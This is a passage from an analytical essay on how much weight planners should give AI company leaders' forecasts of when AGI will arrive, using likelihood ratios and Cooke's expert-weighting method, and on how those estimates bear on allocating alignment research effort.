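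In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that optimists' tendency to become experts made the median date around two decades too early, though elsewhere on the same page it said only "less than a few decades". It estimated that the preference for recording short-range predictions made public statements less than a decade too early. These were judgements, and AI Impacts had no data to measure either effect directly. It also made them when typical forecasts were decades away, so it would be strange to use them to add twenty years to Hassabis's forecast of two or three years.

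Success also affects which builders the public hears from. Altman and Amodei are famous partly because they bet on larger models and the bet succeeded. Vicarious, a company founded in 2010 to build human-level AI, had Musk among its investors and became part of an Alphabet robotics business in 2022. Its founders' dates for AGI get far less attention. A successful bet on larger models is still some evidence of good judgement, especially from people who made it when most of the field disagreed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many equally confident people bet on something else, and nobody has counted them.

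### Builders are not independent witnesses

Altman, Brockman, Musk and Amodei all give early dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be. All four worked at or helped to found OpenAI, and Nolan notes that Anthropic's seven founders came from there. They learned from many of the same people, and they watch the same benchmarks, sales and plans for data centres. If those trends mislead one of them, they will probably mislead the others.

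Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten leaders are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. With a correlation of only 0.2, all 1,334 of Anthropic's respondents are equivalent to about five. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, so these figures are only illustrations. But they show why averaging the dates of several builders helps less than it seems to, and why asking more people in the same company hardly helps.

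Karpathy shares a history with the people who forecast early dates, but his own date is much later. Someone who knows what they know and still disagrees is more useful to a planner than another person who agrees.

### When discounting for motives misleads

Discounting a forecast because of the speaker's motives can lead to serious errors. Almost anyone who gives a date has a motive for it, such as a share price, a rival research programme or a reputation as a sceptic. A planner who looks for motives will probably find them mainly in people they already disagree with. People with motives often have useful information too, since those who profit most from AI see the new models first. By Todd's account, someone who dismissed company leaders as salesmen in early 2025 and relied on superforecasters instead would have expected too little progress over the next 18 months.

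It is safer to base the discount on how the person's earlier dates turned out. That record already reflects exaggeration, optimism and luck, so if a builder's projects usually take twice as long as promised, a planner can correct for that without knowing why. Discounting further because the builder has shares to sell would count the same exaggeration twice.

Motives matter more when a forecaster has no track record, or built one under different incentives. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company's market value has since fallen from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion. Amodei made all his past forecasts before a public share price could react to them. His record is therefore a slightly less reliable guide to the dates he gives from now on, though that is no reason to assume he will exaggerate.

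## Calculating the weight and using it in alignment plans

A planner who has allowed for a builder's motives and inside information still has to turn that judgement into a number. Probability theory supplies the rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the builder would make the statement if the event is coming, divided by the chance that they would make it if it isn't.

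### One builder's statement

Suppose a planner puts 20% on AGI by a given year, which is roughly what the median LEAP expert's answers imply for 2039. A builder says that AGI will arrive by that year. The planner thinks the builder would say so with probability 0.8 if AGI will arrive by then and 0.5 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, and the new estimate is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

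Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such situations, AGI is coming in 20. The builder correctly predicts it in 16 of those and wrongly predicts it in 40 of the other 80. The planner has heard the prediction, so this must be one of those 56 cases, and AGI is coming in 16 of them.

The result depends heavily on what the builder would say if AGI were not coming.

| Chance of the statement if AGI is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
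|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any builder, but a planner can derive them from assumptions about the builder. Suppose the builder is either a salesman, who would predict AGI with probability 0.8 whatever the evidence, or an informed forecaster, who would predict it with probability 0.8 if it is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. If the planner thinks the two are equally likely, the chance of hearing the prediction when AGI isn't coming is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. A planner who is this unsure which kind of builder is speaking should therefore use a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

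If the builder had declined to predict AGI by that year, the estimate would have fallen to about 9%, because the chance of declining is 0.2 if AGI is coming by then and 0.5 if it isn't, a ratio of 0.4. A planner who raises the estimate when builders give early dates but doesn't lower it when they decline to will expect AGI too soon.

A statement that goes against a builder's usual view can be much stronger evidence than one that fits it. Karpathy called AGI a decade away in 2025. Suppose there were a 30% chance he would announce that AGI was coming by the planner's year if that were true, and a 5% chance if it were false. The announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise the planner's estimate from 20% to 60%. The same applies to an enthusiast who suddenly gives a later date.

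The 20% has to be the planner's estimate before considering the builder's view. A planner who reached 20% by reading forecasts from people who had already heard the builder speak has already counted part of that view. Hearing the builder repeat it in another interview adds almost no new evidence.

### Several builders who share information

If three builders make the same statement independently, the planner can multiply by 1.6 three times. The odds become 0.25 × 1.6³ = 1.02, a probability of about 51%. But if the three share all their information and would always say the same thing, the second and third statements add no evidence, and the estimate stays at 29%.

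Most real cases lie between these. For each new builder, the planner should ask how likely the statement is given what the earlier builders have said. Suppose that after the first builder speaks, a second would agree with probability 0.9 if AGI is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio for the second statement is only 1.125, which raises the estimate from 29% to 31%. A third statement with the same ratio raises it to 34%.

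Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors can often add only a very limited amount of information, however many there are. INSEAD Knowledge cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. By the earlier formula for shared errors, a thousand builders with that correlation would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

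A builder who disagrees changes the estimate much more. If one builder has raised it to 29% and another, with separate information, declines to make the same prediction, the ratio of 0.4 lowers the estimate to 14%, which is below where the planner started.

### Averaging forecasts instead

Many planners would find a weighted average more natural. If the builder gives AGI a 90% chance by the given year and the planner gives it 20%, a weight of one eighth on the builder's forecast and seven eighths on the planner's own also produces about 29%. But the weight of one eighth is no easier to justify than the ratio of 1.6, and averaging treats shared information differently.

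Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then sees separate evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence should be at 84%, because the two odds of 7/3 multiply to 49/9. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, which would be right only if they had seen the same evidence. Averaging forecasts is therefore sensible when the builders making them use the same benchmarks and talk to the same people, but too cautious when the forecasters have learned different things.

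Another common method is to take a weighted geometric average, which raises each forecaster's probability to a power and multiplies the results. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that if one expert gives an outcome zero probability, the group's probability for it is also zero. One builder who says "for sure" and means 100% would therefore decide the whole forecast, so a planner who uses this method should first replace such answers with something like 99%.

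Whichever average the planner chooses should combine probabilities, not dates. If one builder is 90% sure that AGI will come between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90% sure of 2045 to 2055, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2036 to 2042, a period that both think unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives substantial probability to both ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls averaging ranges a common and rather severe mistake.

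In their data, the way experts' estimates were combined made a large difference to accuracy. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The right answer was 200, and the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. According to an article by Cooke in the magazine Resources, combining their full probability distributions with equal weights gave a middle estimate of 286, and giving more weight to the experts who had done well on other questions gave 230. Across all the studies, combining distributions with equal weights brought predictions 46% closer to the truth than averaging middle estimates did, and weighting by performance brought them 65% closer.

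A few wild guesses can also distort an average of dates. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts, often enough that adding more experts may not stabilize the average. One builder who says 2300 would move the average of ten dates by nearly thirty years but would hardly change the median.

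### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed his method of weighting experts in the late 1980s. Governments and scientists have used it to judge the safety of nuclear plants, the melting of ice sheets, and the danger from the volcano on Montserrat during its long eruption. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, and the experts don't.
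2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the answer.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration, by checking how often the answers fall inside the ranges and on each side of the middle estimates.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the expert is, since anyone can be right with a range from zero to a billion.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

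The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions, such an expert should expect one answer below their 90% range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half, and one above it. Someone who gets that result scores 1. Someone with two, eight, eight and two scores about 0.62. Someone with four, six, six and four, whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time, scores about 0.006. If their ranges were equally informative, this last expert would receive about a hundredth of the weight of the one who scored 0.62.

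Early tests favoured the method, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that they scored it on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues ran a fairer test on 49 studies, in which 530 experts had answered 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights.

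The differences between experts were also too large to be luck. Cooke and his colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If skill made no difference, the best real expert would have beaten 70% of the best shuffled ones in about 15 of the 49 studies, but this happened in 31. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, and Cooke writes that good performance wasn't related to citations or status. This agrees with DellaVigna and Pope's findings about academics and is another reason not to substitute eminence for a test.

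Discussion among experts can work better than performance weights. Williams and colleagues compared ways of combining experts' views while planning a clinical trial on motor neurone disease. A structured discussion that led to an agreed forecast did better than Cooke's method and equal weights, and all three did better than the individual experts. This was one small exercise, but it suggests that builders who disagree about AGI might learn something by comparing their evidence before anyone weights their answers.

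Nobody has used Cooke's method to weight builders' AGI forecasts in a way that would show whether the method works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved problem for expert judgement about AI risk. An analyst could test builders' calibration by asking for 90% ranges for next year's benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. But people who are good at such questions may not be good at predicting when AGI will arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-range accuracy and views about long-range risk.

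Forecasts on different questions about AI progress also tend to be right or wrong together. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined what happens when test questions share a cause. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%, because a single unforeseeable surprise had moved all the true answers in the same direction.

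Adding questions helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if the answers to every pair of questions have a correlation, in a particular statistical sense, of at least 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Twenty benchmark scores for the same year could easily be that closely correlated. An analyst testing AI builders should therefore also ask about chip factories, electricity prices and regulation, which depend less on how good the next models are.

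### How long a track record has to be

A planner without a formal test might hope to get the ratio from a builder's past predictions. The difficulty is that each builder has made very few that anyone can score. Suppose the planner wants to tell a builder who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. The standard calculation allows a 5% chance of seeing skill where there is none and requires an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists:

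n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the 5%, and the 0.84 from the 80%. The number of forecasts grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Builder's true hit rate | Rate to rule out | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | About 17 |
| 70% | 50% | About 47 |
| 62% | 50% | About 145 |
| 60% | 50% | About 194 |

The third row corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If half of a set of milestones are reached on time, and a builder predicts success for 80% of those and 50% of the rest, then 40 of every 65 predictions of success will be right, or 62%. This builder's prediction should move the planner from 20% to 29%, but the builder would need about 145 separate predictions to show that they were better than a coin flip, which would take 36 years at four predictions a year.

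Comparing two builders is harder still, because it takes about 93 forecasts from each to distinguish one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions in total across all the people it follows.

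A hit rate also omits what the builder said about milestones that didn't arrive, which the planner needs to calculate the likelihood ratio. In the example, the salesman and the informed forecaster each have a 0.8 probability of predicting a milestone that arrives, so a correct prediction doesn't help to tell them apart, but their statements about milestones that failed to arrive do. If the builder promised one of these, the chance that the builder is an informed forecaster falls from 50% to 20%, the ratio falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, and the estimate for AGI falls from 29% to 23%. If the builder was asked about it and declined to promise it, that chance rises to 80%, the ratio to 2.5, and the estimate to 38%.

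One case moves the estimate this far only because the example includes just two very different kinds of builder. Most real builders are probably somewhere in between, in which case the sample sizes in the table apply. Still, a planner with an hour to review a builder's record should look for milestones that never arrived and check what the builder said about them.

### Can the planner just multiply the wait?

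Todd found that leaders' six-month promises take about six to 18 months. This suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply a leader's lead time by one to three. In August 2026, Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. With this correction, his date becomes a range from the end of 2026 to autumn 2027, and Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 becomes October 2028 to October 2035.

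The range for Hassabis rests on very little evidence. Todd looked back over 18 months, so no three-year promise made in that period could have come due. Even if the finding is exactly right for six-month promises, evidence from a single lead time can't show whether leaders take up to three times as long as they say or are up to a year late however far ahead they look. The second rule would give a range of October 2028 to October 2030 for Hassabis.

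The causes of delay probably differ as well. A product promised in six months usually exists in some form already, and the remaining work is testing, fixing and finding enough chips. AGI predicted in several years may depend on a method nobody has found, and we have no reason to expect the delay in finding it to be proportional to the original estimate.

Older predictions with longer lead times give an idea of how far off the rule can be.

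| Prediction | Promised wait | Actual wait | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, AI writes 90% of code (2025), if he meant Anthropic's own | 6 months | About 7 months | 1.2 |
| Legg, "proto-AGI" (2011), if Gato counts | 8 years | About 10 years | 1.3 |
| Musk, a million robotaxis (2019) | Under 2 years | More than 6 years | More than 3 |
| Sarnoff, television as an industry (1928) | 5 years | About 20 years | About 4 |
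| Simon and Newell, computer chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Kurzweil, a typewriter that takes dictation (1982) | 3 years | About 31 years | About 10 |

These cases are too few and too well known to give an average, but they show that three is not a safe upper limit once the wait is longer than a few months. The rule also doesn't allow for events that come early. In 2016 AI researchers expected AI to take 35 years to succeed at the Putnam competition, and it took nine, a multiple of about 0.3. The rule is a reasonable first guess for Altman's date, but for dates several years away the planner should go back to the likelihood ratio and keep a wide range.

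### When a new estimate changes the plan

Raising the probability of AGI by the given year from 20% to 29% matters only if it changes what someone does. Suppose an alignment team can spend next year on one of two projects. The first prepares for early AGI, for example by improving monitoring for models like today's, and is worth 3 units if AGI comes by the given year and nothing if it comes later. The second is slower, such as training new researchers, and is worth 1 unit if AGI comes later and nothing otherwise.

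If the chance of early AGI is *p*, the expected values are 3*p* for the early-AGI project and 1 − *p* for the slower project, which are equal when *p* is 25%. At 20%, the slower project is better, by 0.80 to 0.60. A fairly weak piece of evidence that raises *p* to about 29% reverses the decision, because the early-AGI project is then better, by 0.86 to 0.71.

To make this choice, the planner only needs to know whether the ratio is above 1.33, the value that raises the probability from 20% to 25%. Since the builder would say AGI is coming with probability 0.8 if it were, the ratio is above 1.33 if the builder would say the same thing less than 60% of the time when it weren't.

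A team can also calculate the value of listening to the builder. If it ignores the builder, it chooses the slower project and expects 0.80 units. If it chooses the early project when the builder predicts AGI and the slower one otherwise, it expects 0.88. The 10% gain is worth having but wouldn't justify much expense.

If the early work is worth *k* times as much as the slower work, the plan switches at a probability of 1/(1 + *k*), which is 50% when *k* is 1 and 10% when *k* is 9. In either case, 20% and 29% lead to the same plan, so there is no point arguing about the builder's credibility. The value of *k* is usually at least as uncertain as the date of AGI, although people argue about it much less.

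The sharp switch at 25% also depends on the tenth researcher on a project adding as much as the first. Researchers usually try the best ideas first, so later effort adds less. Suppose each doubling of effort on a project adds the same value. The best share of effort for the early project is then 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), and the planner always puts some effort into both.

| What the planner hears | Estimate | Best share for early AGI if returns are constant | Best share if returns diminish |
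|---|---|---|---|
| The builder declines to predict AGI | 9% | None | 23% |
| Nothing, or a builder who would say it regardless | 20% | None | 43% |
| One builder with a ratio of 1.6 | 29% | All | 55% |
| One builder with a ratio of 4 | 50% | All | 75% |

With diminishing returns, the builder's statement moves about an eighth of the budget instead of all of it, and mistakes about the ratio do less harm. These shares describe the whole field's effort. If other people already put 70% of their effort into preparing for early AGI, a planner who wants 55% overall should spend the next dollar on slower work. A doctoral student, who can't easily divide a career, should look at what the field lacks.

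Sarma and colleagues would rely less on the estimate. They advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. This works well when preparations are cheap compared with the possible loss. But a funder choosing between two good projects still needs at least a rough probability.

### The argument over short timelines

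Some people who work on AI safety think *k* is large, so most effort should go into preparing for early AGI even if it is less likely than late AGI. Delaney collects the main reasons in *What timelines to act on*. If AGI comes early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more. Early AGI will probably resemble current systems, which makes it easier to know what would help. A team that prepares for early AGI can also change its plans if AGI comes late, while a team that has prepared only for late AGI will have no time to change if it comes early.

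Other reasons favour slower work. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some projects, such as international agreements and new academic fields, have steps that must happen in order and can't be hurried at the end. This weakens the argument about changing plans, since a field founded after 2027 will have had less than ten years to develop by 2037.

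Two people with identical AGI timelines can reasonably make opposite plans if they disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose early and late AGI are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is early and 2% if it is late. More than 90% of the danger then lies in the early cases, so there is more to prevent there. But if the chances of catastrophe are 99% and 80%, about 95% of the good outcomes lie in the late cases, and someone might do more by improving the odds in those.

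In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill point out that preventing AI systems from seizing control is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which most of the debate had left out. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimate how good the future would be in each if people avoided an AI takeover.

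Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities for each AGI arrival date. For 2027, Taylor estimated a 76% chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, 97% of avoiding other catastrophes, 57% of putting people with good enough values in charge, and 50% of avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining. The product is 0.21. For 2035, Taylor got 0.27, about 30% more, and MacAskill's separate estimates made the 2035 future about 50% more valuable than the 2027 one. Both think that a small group is more likely to seize power if AGI arrives very early, and that authoritarian governments will have more influence if it arrives very late.

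This could change the plan in the running example. Suppose the threefold advantage of early work counts only the reduction in takeover risk. If the future is worth 30% to 50% more when AGI comes later, the advantage shrinks to between 2 and 2.3, and the switch point rises from 25% to between 30% and 34%. The planner at 29% would then return to the slower project. But Taylor and MacAskill admit that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, so a planner shouldn't rely heavily on their estimates.

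Taylor and MacAskill think researchers who already know the field should probably focus on early AGI, because they can start at once. Funders should plan more for AGI around 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two without enough trained people to hire. If the effective altruism community keeps growing by 10% to 25% a year, its resources would be two to six times larger after another eight years. For work on making the future better, as opposed to preventing a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on dates ten or more years away.

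The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Even forecasters known for early dates have wide ranges. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but planning only for that year would ignore most of his forecast. He gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then, his median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it will come after 2050.

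Ord's median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, though he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He still sees value in slow projects such as books. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that such AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He once worried that there wasn't time to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, and is now glad he wrote it. He recommends that governments hedge more against early AI, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting on it instead of just hedging.

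His calculation is sound for a project whose value doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, as long as it arrives after the book. As Ord acknowledges, the calculation leaves out the possibility that a shorter project would do far more good if AGI comes early, which has a 20% chance. If the shorter project would do three times as much good in that case, the slow project still has the higher expected value, 0.80 to 0.60, as in the example. If it would do five times as much, the shorter project has the higher expected value.

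Some slow research may be useful even if AGI comes early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that people could start long projects now so that AI agents can take them over in a couple of years. Someone planning for that handover would probably spend more time stating the problem clearly and less on finishing the first few results. The idea depends on AI agents being capable and trustworthy enough to continue alignment research, and making them trustworthy is part of the research's purpose.

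Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early AGI are slightly stronger, and suggests aiming at the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one gives AGI a 30% chance. That date is around 2028 for Kokotajlo and in the mid-2040s for the median LEAP expert, whose definition of AGI is stricter. The choice of forecaster changes the date far more than the choice between the 30th percentile and the median, so a planner who follows this rule still has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

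### A checklist for a new statement

When a builder next gives a date for AGI, a planner can work through these steps:

1. Restate the remark as a forecast that you could score, working from the original words.
2. Write down your own estimate for the same event, and check whether it already takes this builder's views into account.
3. Estimate how likely the builder was to say this if AGI is coming by then, and how likely if it isn't. What the builder said last year, and what people in similar jobs say, can help with both.
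4. Work out a new estimate with a low ratio and another with a high one, such as 1 and 4.
5. Reduce the ratio if other builders with the same information have already said the same thing. Include those who gave later dates or declined to give one.
6. Check whether your plan would differ between the two new estimates. If it wouldn't, stop.
7. If it would, move part of the effort, starting with whatever is easiest to reverse.
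8. Write down what would make you change the ratio, and when you will look again.

In the last step, news about AI and news about the builder call for different changes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink a late date if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to raise the estimated probability of AGI, no matter who predicted the event. The weight on a builder should change when we learn how that builder's statements relate to the evidence.

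| Observation | Change to the builder's ratio |
|---|---|
| A milestone the builder promised doesn't arrive | Lower it |
| A milestone doesn't arrive, and the builder had declined to promise it | Raise it |
| The builder predicts something that most forecasters thought unlikely, and it happens | Raise it, but only slightly after one case |
| The builder gives a later date after disappointing results | Raise it, since the dates seem to follow the evidence |
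| The builder gives the same number of years every year, whatever happens | Move it towards 1 |
| Private messages or spending contradict the public date | Move it towards 1, and use the private evidence instead |
| The builder leaves the laboratory | Lower it for dates in the next year or two |
| Several builders change their dates after the same event | Count the changes as one piece of evidence |
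| The builder changes the definition of AGI | Treat the statement as a new forecast and start again from the first step |
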